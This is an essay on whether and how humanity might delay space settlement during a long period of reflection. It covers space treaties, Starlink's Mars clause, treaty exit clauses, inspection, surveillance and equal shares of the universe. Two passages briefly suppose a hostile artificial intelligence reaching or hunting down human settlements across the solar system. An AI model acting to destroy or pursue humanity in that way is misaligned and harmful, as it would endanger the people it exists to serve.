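Article II bars states from acquiring territory in space. UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs, explains that using or occupying a place does not give a state a claim to it. Locke's emigrants could found a commonwealth on any land that nobody possessed, but under Article II no member state may claim Mars, even though nobody possesses it. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* notes a dispute over whether the ban also covers private owners.

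Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their citizens and companies do in space, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise those activities. The United States would therefore be responsible for a settlement founded by an American company, even if the US government had nothing to do with the plan. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object is also liable for damage the object does to other member states or their people.

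Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty is the main obstacle to leaving a state's jurisdiction by settling in space. Under the text in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its personnel, even on another celestial body. A settler who lands on Mars in an American spacecraft remains under American jurisdiction, much as a sailor does aboard an American ship on the high seas. The treaty is less clear about a child born on Mars, who was never part of a crew, or a house that settlers build from Martian rock.

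Only states can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty. Under Article XVI, withdrawal takes effect a year after a government gives written notice. A government that gave notice five months before a seven-month flight to Mars would be out of the treaty when its settlers landed, but the settlers would still be subject to its laws. Many lawyers also regard the treaty's ban on claiming territory as customary law, which would bind a state even after it withdrew.

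A settlement could still declare independence, as colonies on Earth have done, but the treaty contains no procedure for this. The settlers would need other governments to recognise them, or would have to be so far away that recognition made no difference. The treaty is very useful for the reflection because it makes some state answerable for every launch, but a state can withdraw with a year's notice, which is very short for a restraint that might have to last thousands of years.

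### The "free planet" in a customer contract

Coverage Critic's *Starlink’s Terms Of Service & Mars* (2020) reproduces an early version of the terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. California law governed services on or around the Earth and the Moon, but customers had to recognise Mars as "a free planet" over which no government on Earth had authority. The Mars clause also covered people travelling there in SpaceX's Starship "or other colonization spacecraft".

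SpaceX has since changed some of the wording but kept the claim. In a September 2025 copy of Starlink's US terms, Texas law replaces California law and the word "colonization" is gone. A March 2026 copy of Starlink's terms for aircraft customers applies the law of the country where they use the service, but still treats Mars as free. In both versions, disputes on Mars are to be settled by "self-governing principles, established in good faith, at the time of Martian settlement".

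The space lawyer Antonino Salmeri (2020) argued that the clause is void because America's treaty obligations take precedence over a company's contracts. Phaup agrees, and adds that the United States keeps jurisdiction over SpaceX's spacecraft because it registers them. If a court struck out the clause, the rest of the contract would stay in force. The contract also sends all disputes to an arbitrator under American rules, with no exception for Mars.

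The clause would not give settlers much freedom even if it were valid. It does not specify who would establish the principles of self-government, and a company that owned the rockets and the only network would have great influence over them. Under the same terms, Starlink can change the contract on a month's notice, and a customer who keeps using the service agrees to the changes. A settler on Mars with no other way to call home would be consenting as Hume's sleeping passenger consents to his captain. Settlers would have even less choice if someone also controlled their air, as Cockell fears.

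### The case for waiting

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would endanger humanity. He criticises people he calls "space expansionists", who usually claim that settlements would protect humanity from extinction. Boston Review counts Musk among them. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he regards expansion as an existential risk in its own right. Rockets that can carry settlers can also carry warheads, and anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

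Deudney compares a settled solar system to the Polynesian islands "with hydrogen bombs". *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on the EA Forum, replies that bombs matter much less if settlements are so far apart that the bombs take months or years to arrive, because the targets have time to prepare. Worlds that hardly deal with each other may also have little to fight about. Deudney accepts that energy beams, which might strike almost instantly between nearby planets, could not do so across the outer solar system.

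The reply works better for war than for the loss of control. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that spreading to other stars could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Settlers on distant worlds would evolve in different directions, and no common government could keep the peace between them. Distance may protect settlements from one another's missiles, but it also prevents anyone from inspecting what they build.

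Bleddyn Bowen, a scholar of space policy, considers Deudney's critique necessary but doubts his claim that working together in space leads countries to cooperate on Earth. Bowen thinks cooperation in space mostly reflects existing relations. If so, a joint Mars mission would be a poor way to build the trust that a period of reflection needs, because rivals would abandon it as soon as they fell out.

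Caleb Peppiatt's *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) rests on the suffering that settlement might cause. Settlers could take factory farming to other planets, seed worlds where animals would evolve and suffer, found totalitarian regimes or create vast numbers of artificial minds in misery. Peppiatt argues that nobody should take an action now if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is effectively irreversible.
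2. It carries a real risk of catastrophe, even if nobody can estimate how bad the catastrophe would be.
3. Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
4. People can postpone the action without losing comparable benefits.

A habitat near Earth does not meet the first condition, while a ship carrying self-copying machines to another star probably meets all four. Mars is harder to classify. Peppiatt counts self-sufficient, autonomous colonies among the irreversible steps, but told a reader that the argument leaves room for settlement within the solar system, which people might govern more reliably. A self-sufficient city on Mars would be both. The most useful test may be whether the city can send out further colonies without help, because people on Earth would then lose control of much more than Mars.

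Precaution can also be a reason to leave Earth. Extinction and permanent world tyranny are both irreversible, and humanity may be more exposed to them while everyone lives on one planet. Peppiatt's argument is strongest if waiting is safe and has few downsides.

Christiano guessed that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, 10,000 years of reflection would lose 0.001 per cent and a million years would lose 0.1 per cent. Reflection would make up for the 10,000-year loss if it raised the future's expected value by one part in 100,000.

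The estimate applies to humanity as a whole. A group that waits while a rival claims the nearest stars could lose far more, and a 60-year-old woman who wants to see Mars would lose her only chance. Waiting also carries a risk of catastrophe. Even in a world as safe as Jebari and Adler require, that risk would be about 1 per cent over 10,000 years, which is 1,000 times the loss that Christiano estimates from the delay. The main drawback of a long wait is therefore that humanity might not survive it, and people who want to leave the Earth say that they can reduce that risk.

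### The case for going

A species that lives in several places is harder to wipe out. SpaceX gives this as its reason for settling Mars, and The Independent's *SpaceX outlines plan for self-sustaining civilization on Mars* (2026) quotes the phrase "species-level redundancy" from the company's filing. Stoner's *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species* disputes that people have a duty to make humanity last as long as possible, and argues that someone can prefer an earlier extinction without hating humankind. Few supporters of the reflection would agree, since it can only help if somebody survives to finish it.

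Ord's plan gives a different reason to doubt the argument that settling space would help humanity survive. In his plan, the reflection starts only after humanity has reached existential security, so a second home matters much less during the reflection than before it. But security depends on institutions that might fail, so a town on Mars would be a sensible backup. It would not have to be fully independent. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that it could help by outlasting a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then sending people back to Earth.

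How well settlements protect humanity depends on the danger. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that disease, war, tyranny and permanently bad values are somewhat more likely to reach one planet if they have reached another. He thinks a hostile artificial intelligence would probably reach them all. *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that some settlers would deliberately isolate themselves, for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons or to keep out dangerous messages, and that only a few such settlements would need to survive for humanity to have a long future. A commenter objected that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, so a hostile AI that could destroy humanity on Earth could probably hunt down people elsewhere in the solar system.

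The safest refuge is a distant, self-sufficient settlement that ignores all messages from outside, including orders to come home. Such a settlement is also the hardest to inspect or recall, so nobody can have its full protection and keep control of it. A town on Mars that still trades with Earth gives less protection, but it would survive many of the disasters that worry people most, and the rest of humanity could still bargain with it.

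Some groups might want a refuge from the world government in case it became a tyranny that nobody could remove. A habitat near Earth would not protect them, because the tyrants could reach it in days. A settlement on Mars would be safer once it could feed itself, and one around another star would be safer still. But a tyranny would also control the launch sites, so people who wanted a refuge would have to build it while the government was still decent enough to let them, when the need for it would seem least urgent.

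Andrew Kao suggests that settlers could continue the reflection on the way. If nothing can travel faster than light, their journey will take thousands, millions or even billions of years, and they will probably have few resources and little else to decide. They could rearrange their society as they learned. If they concluded that settling space was wrong, they could "simply turn back home or, worst case, self-destruct".

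The journey to the nearest star would be much too short for 10,000 years of reflection. At a tenth of light speed, the travellers would need a destination 1,000 light years away. They would also be like-minded people talking mainly to one another, so the polarisation that Sunstein describes would be likely. Having given up everything to reach a new world, they would have a strong motive to conclude that reaching it was right. Kao's ship might be a valuable experiment in living, but its passengers could speak only for themselves, and humanity would have to trust them to turn back.

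### Whether a ship can promise to turn back

Suppose 1,000 volunteers ask to travel to Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed. They promise to come home if, after reflection, either they or the people on Earth decide against settling the stars.

They would first need enough fuel to keep the promise. A ship that goes to the star and stops there has to change its speed twice, by a tenth of light speed each time. A ship that turns back on the way has to do so four times, because it must also speed up towards Earth and then stop when it arrives. The fuel this takes follows from the rocket equation:

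starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(total change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

With a very advanced engine whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of light speed, the one-way ship would need about 6.4 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives, and the ship that could turn back would need about 54.

Inspectors could check before launch that the ship carried the extra fuel, but not what the crew did with it later. The crew could burn it on the way out to travel at a fifth of light speed and reach the star in 21 years instead of 42, but they would then have no fuel to come home. They might offer to refuel there, but that would require settling the new system, because they would have to mine it and build factories.

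The crew's motives would change too. A woman who was 30 at launch would be 52 when an order sent in the twentieth year reached her, and 74 when she got home. If the order arrived in the fortieth year, she would probably die on the way back. Her children, who had never made the promise themselves, would be giving up a world they had prepared for all their lives to go to a planet they had never seen.

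Earth would have few ways to compel the crew. It could send a faster ship after them, but that ship could also be used to settle the star. Engineers could lock the landing craft until a coded permission arrived from Earth, but people who can keep a starship working for 40 years could probably break the lock. A bomb that Earth could set off by radio would be harder to ignore, but it would kill everyone on board, including those born during the voyage, and people would have good reason to flee an authority prepared to use it.

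An uncrewed probe would be easier to recall than a crew, because it has no children and doesn't have to return. Its builders could design it to shut down unless it regularly received permission to continue. Everyone else would still have to trust the builders, and a fault in a self-copying probe could spread to all its copies before anyone on Earth knew.

Even quite reliable travellers would be a danger in large numbers, because a single disobedient ship could settle a star. Before launch, a group that changes its mind only has to leave the ship, and inspectors can see whether it has. The rest of humanity can reliably stop a mission to the stars only while the ship is still within reach.

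## Rules that let groups leave but still forbid some acts

A country that leaves the reflection might only want its own courts and schools and no part in the debate. The rest of humanity could accept that as long as the country didn't send probes to other stars. A possible compromise is therefore to let groups opt out of the inquiry, the institutions that run it and its final verdict, but still forbid acts such as launching those probes.

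The compromise resembles Ord's proposal to lock in only a few constraints, and it fits the view that leaving doesn't release anyone from the duty not to harm others. Neither Ord nor MacAskill has drafted such a rule, so its details have to come mainly from existing treaties between states. International law presumes against partial exit, so a state normally has to leave a whole treaty or none of it (Helfer 2010, *Exiting Custom*). The founders of a reflection could avoid this problem by writing one treaty on the inquiry, which any group could leave at a few months' notice, and another on restraint, which no group could leave unilaterally.

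### What the rule would have to settle

The list of forbidden acts could be short. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that new space laws could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there, or could allow only trips that are verifiably scientific. He also mentions limits that would start only when the space economy reached 1 per cent the size of Earth's, which would leave a few thousand settlers on an asteroid largely free to do as they liked.

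The rule also has to cover preparations, because a group that could legally do everything short of launching might then launch before anyone could stop it. Suppose inspectors visit every six months, governments need three months to agree on a response, and the response takes nine months to work. A group that began cheating just after a visit would have 18 months before anyone stopped it. The rule must therefore forbid any work that would bring a group within 18 months of a launch. If a probe takes five years to build, the group may do the first three and a half years' work. If it takes one year, even a ban on starting is not enough, because the group could finish before anyone stopped it. Inspectors would then have to come more often or keep track of the materials.

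A panel could decide whether a particular act is forbidden, with leavers and members each choosing half of its seats. If leavers judged their own acts, the rule would restrain nobody, and if the authority judged them, it could call anything it disliked a threat to the future. The authority might ground a suspicious rocket for 90 days, but it would need the panel's approval for a longer ban. If the panel split evenly, the rocket should probably stay on the ground, since people can usually make up for a delay but cannot undo a launch.

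People who leave should be able to come back, especially those whose parents chose for them. But if groups could return without conditions, a group could leave whenever its dues were high and come back in time to vote on the verdict. A waiting period before it regained its vote would discourage this. Returning individuals would not need to wait, since one person's vote is unlikely to change the result.

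### Why exit clauses can help people to join

States leave treaties more often than most lawyers assume. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onward, states withdrew about once every ten days. But only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 (3.5 per cent) had ever had a member withdraw. Many withdrawals were routine, as when a government left an outdated labour treaty to join the revised version.

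Helfer argues that an exit clause works like insurance, because governments are more willing to join a treaty and accept demanding terms if they can leave when it turns out badly. Suppose a group thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 4 from the reflection and a 30 per cent chance of losing 10 because the reflection turns oppressive. Joining is then worth 2.8 − 3, or −0.2, so the group stays out. If it could leave an oppressive reflection and lose only 2 in total, joining would be worth 2.8 − 0.6, or 2.2. Under the compromise, it could leave but would still be bound by restraint, so it might lose 5 in total. Joining would still be worth 2.8 − 1.5, or 1.3.

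If a treaty is too easy to leave, states may threaten to leave whenever it becomes inconvenient, and their partners will invest less in an arrangement that may not last. Negotiators can make leaving harder, which also keeps out governments that were never serious. Keeping them out is an advantage for an ordinary treaty, which can do without half-hearted members, but not in a long reflection, where restraint depends on every state that has rockets, however reluctant.

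Some negotiators have removed exit altogether. When the five countries around the Caspian Sea agreed to protect it from pollution, the drafters deleted a withdrawal clause so that none could back out. All five had to ratify the treaty before it took effect. Requiring everyone to ratify would be risky for all of humanity, since a single refusal would prevent restraint from starting. It might work better if the few states able to launch probes joined first and the others followed.

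Exit clauses also let a state that is tired of a treaty leave, which it must do publicly, instead of cheating in secret. Helfer describes permissive exit clauses as a safety valve for members that would otherwise break the rules habitually. Similarly, a people that could openly leave the debate during the reflection would have less reason to send insincere delegates or hide its real plans.

### Three departures

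Each of the following treaties lets a state leave, but the state remained bound by other rules afterwards.

| Treaty | Notice | Reason the leaver must give | What still bound the leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | Extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests | Orders of the UN Security Council |
| Treaty on European Union | Two years, unless the parties agree otherwise | None | The withdrawal agreement |
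| Whaling convention | About six months | None | The law of the sea |

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give three months' notice and explain why it is leaving, but lets that state judge whether its reason is good enough. North Korea first gave notice in March 1993, after international inspectors asked to see two undeclared sites, but suspended its withdrawal a day before the three months ran out. In January 2003, just after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it would leave the next day because it had already served all but one day of its notice. Other members have never agreed on whether this was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions and ordered it to give up its nuclear programme, which it has not done.

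Only one of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's roughly 190 members has announced its withdrawal. That is a good record by most standards, but the state that left built nuclear weapons, which the treaty was meant to prevent. If a reflection copied Article X, a group could declare that events had threatened its supreme interests, give three months' notice, and then launch its probes.

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union gives both sides more time. Britain voted to leave in June 2016, gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, ten months after the original deadline. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that Britain could cancel its notice without the other members' consent. An exit process this long would take up much of a five-year reflection, though it would suit one that lasted 10,000 years.

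Britain also left the EU only partially. To keep the Irish border open, it agreed that Northern Ireland would keep following many EU rules on goods, although Britain no longer votes on those rules. Groups that leave the reflection but are still forbidden some acts could likewise be bound by rules they have no vote on. They should therefore keep a vote on those prohibitions, even if they have given up their votes on everything else.

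Japan left the whaling convention after failing to change its rules from within. In September 2018, members voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow some commercial hunting. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters, and it ended its research hunts in the Antarctic. It still has a duty under the law of the sea to cooperate in conserving whales. Moving the hunting closer to home made the dispute easier to live with but did not end it, because whales swim across borders.

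### Where treaties are a poor guide

States that leave international organisations often rejoin. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. Helfer found that they all returned within a few years, that the organisations agreed to treat their departure as a temporary absence, and that returning states often paid part of their missed dues. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992, helped found a rival body and rejoined in 2002. The United States used its departures from two UN agencies to press for changes, and rejoined after getting them.

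These returns were possible because the treaties still existed and the harm was limited. Even North Korea could still dismantle its weapons. A group that had sent self-copying probes to other stars could apologise, pay its dues and rejoin the assembly, but it could not bring the probes back. The record of exit clauses therefore supports a right to leave the inquiry, where a mistaken departure does little harm, but provides hardly any support for a right to abandon restraint.

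Withdrawal rates that ordinary treaties can survive would also be far too high for a period of reflection. Helfer's totals come to about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. If 200 states each had a 5 per cent chance of abandoning restraint within 60 years, the chance that all of them would keep to it is about 0.004 per cent. Few of the states that left would want to do anything terrible, but the period of reflection might fail if even one did.

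Leaving can harm a group even when it is lawful. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, argues that withdrawal harms a state's relations with the remaining members in particular, who then ratify fewer agreements with it. When an arrangement covers nearly everyone, nearly every possible partner is a remaining member. This could deter a reckless state from leaving, but it would be just as hard on a harmless religious community that needed to import medicine. The rule might therefore forbid members to cut off trade with groups that leave but still refrain from the forbidden acts.

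### A peaceful group that refuses inspection

Suppose the country of five million leaves by a fair vote, promises restraint and lets unhappy citizens go. It has one launch site, which it says is for weather satellites, and it refuses to admit inspectors because it considers them agents of the authority it has just left.

A country's refusal to be inspected is evidence against it, and the evidence is stronger when the inspections are mild. Suppose outsiders initially see a 2 per cent chance that the country is preparing a forbidden launch, and that a guilty country would certainly refuse inspection, as would one innocent country in ten. After the refusal, the chance of guilt is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17 per cent. If inspectors read private letters and question children, perhaps half of all innocent countries would refuse, and the chance of guilt would be only about 4 per cent.

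The authority could offer inspectors from other groups that have left, or limit inspections to the launch site. Outsiders could also watch the site from orbit and track purchases of rocket parts. If the country rejected all of this and had no equipment that could bring it within 18 months of a launch, the others should leave it alone, as they would the fishing village. If it did have such equipment, refusing every kind of check should itself count as a breach. The others could then disable the launch site or block its supplies, but they would have no reason to take over the country's schools and courts.

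This gives the country much of what it wanted. It would still have to prove something to people whose authority it rejects, and a country that regarded any outside inspection as tyranny would not accept the compromise. North Korea's departure began with a dispute over inspections.

### How far monitoring might have to go

One objection is that someone would have to monitor the groups that leave, which might require the same power that a right to leave should restrain. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes how intrusive this monitoring could become. Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been useful or mixed, but one might be a black ball, which by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If a discovery let almost anyone kill millions of people, a state would have to catch every attempt in advance.

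Bostrom's most extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software examines what they do. If the wearer seems to be preparing something dangerous, an officer looks at the pictures and may send a drone or the police. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

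In such a world, a group that left could not avoid the safeguards by objecting to them on principle. Bostrom writes that even an otherwise well-governed state would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists if it rejected the safeguards because its constitution protected privacy. He imagines inspection with "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary" to stop states from rebuilding nuclear weapons.

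How much surveillance these rules require depends on who could commit the forbidden act. Bostrom distinguishes dangers that almost anyone could cause from those that only a few powerful states could, and he doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help much with the second kind. If launching a probe takes a large site and years of work, inspectors can watch the site and leave private homes alone. But if somebody could build one in a warehouse, inspectors would have to watch every warehouse, including those of people who had never left. The compromise would then offer leavers little more than freedom of belief under constant surveillance.

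Technical design might also limit abuse. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which a search needs the permission of several independent bodies and reveals only what the searcher needs to know. Suppose there are five such bodies, two of them chosen by leavers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified search and a 20 per cent chance of approving an abusive one.

| Approvals needed | Justified searches that go ahead | Abusive searches that go ahead |
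|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Nearly 100% | 67% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

Requiring approval from three of the five bodies stops most of the abuse and almost none of the justified searches, while requiring all five blocks two in five justified searches. But these figures assume that the bodies decide independently, and a frightened public or a determined ruler could influence all of them at once. Bostrom warns that even a surveillance system kept on standby risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone may later activate it. He reaches no overall verdict on whether the safety would be worth that risk. A group that left for fear of such misuse might be right to do so, even if every inspector had behaved perfectly so far.

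### An equal share of the universe

Groups would need less watching if they had less to gain by breaking the rule. One way to arrange this is MacAskill's 2018 idea of dividing the universe equally among ten billion living people and letting them trade. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, he put each share at perhaps a thousand galaxies. His later book *What We Owe the Future* describes a milder version, quoted in Reason, in which people with different ideas of a good society trade and compromise until "everyone gets most of what they want".

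Such rules would suit the compromise well, provided that leavers kept their shares of the universe. A group that had given up the debate could still expect to live by its own beliefs in its own part of it. If it lost its share by leaving, it would have a new reason to seize what it could.

Guaranteed shares would work best on groups that might leave out of fear, because a guarantee that people believed would remove the distrust that makes both sides leave in the two-group game. They would do less to deter groups that might leave out of ambition. Suppose a group with 1 per cent of the world's people is guaranteed 1 per cent of the universe, and would lose all of it if a surprise launch failed. If the group values every galaxy equally, it gains on average from any launch with more than a 1 per cent chance of winning everything. But if it considers a hundredth of the universe nine-tenths as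 good as all of it, it should launch only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of success.

Trade would give ambitious groups less reason to launch. Most people have no use for a distant galaxy and might exchange theirs for something nearer, such as a larger part of the solar system. If an ambitious group could increase its share from 1 per cent to 20 per cent this way, a launch would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were better than one in five. However, poor people might sell their shares early and cheaply, before the reflection had shown what they were worth. Banning sales until the end of the reflection would protect them, but the ambitious group would then have to wait for its galaxies.

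It is also unclear who should get a share. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill asks whether future generations, past generations and digital people should count, and what to do about people who do not value owning distant stars. If only people alive at the start received shares, some 400 later generations would depend on inheritance. If the authority redivided everything each generation, groups would gain by having more children. A country of five million that grew by 1 per cent a year would have over 700 million people after 500 years, and could claim more than a hundred times as many galaxies.

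Enforcement is the hardest part. MacAskill said only that there were questions about whether anyone could enforce the division into the future, and some arguments that they could. While everyone is still in the solar system, inspectors can protect the shares by preventing launches, so the shares would depend on restraint and could not replace it. After the launches, a court on Earth could do nothing if one owner occupied another's galaxies millions of light years away. Advanced AI systems sent with every ship might enforce the agreement, since MacAskill thinks such systems could make commitments bind indefinitely. But that would fix the ownership of nearly everything for ever, perhaps before people had decided, through the reflection, whether anyone should own a galaxy.

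The authority could make a weaker promise that nobody would end up with less than an equal share without agreeing to it. It would not yet say which galaxies people would get or whether they would own them individually. This would reassure frightened groups and leave the reflection free to find something better. But a group that doubted the authority's word would still want its galaxies now.

### Whether to fix the right to leave for ever

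An authority could abolish the right to leave just when people most needed it. The founders might therefore make that right unamendable, which would itself be a form of lock-in. *What We Owe the Future* accepts the paradox that a society has to make some institutions permanent to stop something worse from locking in everything else. In a passage Schliesser quotes, MacAskill argues that if lock-in will happen either way, "we should push towards" values that are open-minded and morally exploratory.

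The review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* points out that openness is itself a controversial value that future generations may regret, though it still considers openness the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. They might also have practical reasons to regret a right to leave. If somebody discovered how to build a probe in a warehouse, a right that had been safe for 3,000 years would suddenly be dangerous, and people could not respond if the rule were unamendable.

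The founders could make the right to leave permanent but allow the list of forbidden acts to change. The authority might then keep adding to the list until groups had no reason to leave. MacAskill's suggestion that major new laws should expire unless people renew them would help. Each added ban could lapse after 20 years unless the panel confirmed it, so an emergency measure against warehouse probes would not become permanent by default.

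Another method is to let only the people who hold a right give it up. The US Constitution does this for the Senate, where no state can lose its equal vote without its own consent. By the same rule, the authority could not cancel a group's right to leave unless the group agreed. But a group's leaders might trade the right for money or power, and a minority within the group that had been counting on it would lose it too. A referendum would be safer than relying on the leaders' consent, and a second referendum 30 years later would give many of the group's children a say.

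These arrangements still involve some lock-in, because they make certain changes very difficult. Locking in a right to leave is easier to defend than locking in a moral doctrine, since someone who dislikes the right doesn't have to use it. But restraints bind people whether they like them or not, so they need some way to end.

### Other ways to check the authority

Rules with an end date could give people some of the benefits of a right to leave without requiring anyone to leave. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill gives the example of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade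 countries other than the United States to join, a benefit Helfer also finds in exit clauses.

The reflection could continue past a set end date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally set to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Hanson's contented majority could extend the reflection in the same way.

For restraint, the greater danger is that it lapses too easily. If restraint lapsed every 20 years unless people renewed it, a 10,000-year reflection would need 500 renewals. Even if each had a 99.9 per cent chance of passing, the chance that all of them passed would be only about 61 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be under 1 per cent. So restraint should not end as soon as a vote fails. It could continue for another ten years while groups negotiated what should replace it. The inquiry and its offices could close if nobody renewed them, because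 people could always reopen them.

Renewal votes can also give groups that leave a say in the rules that still bind them. Northern Ireland's Assembly votes every four or eight years on whether to keep applying most of the EU's rules on goods. If it voted no, those rules would lapse two years later, giving Britain and the EU time to find another arrangement.

Dividing power would help people who could not afford to leave. One body could run the inquiry, another could inspect launch sites, a third could judge disputes, and several governments could keep their own armed forces. In Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser complains that MacAskill worries that technology could cause lock-in but shows no interest in the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology captured a single world government, that government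 might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Divided powers would protect a poor village as well as a rich state, since a judge can stop an abusive inspector whether or not the victims are able to leave. They work less well against a mistake that all the bodies share. If judges, inspectors and voters had all grown up believing that a small sect was dangerous, each might sincerely approve its persecution. With a right to leave, the sect could escape without persuading a single judge, but only if the people who controlled the border let it through.
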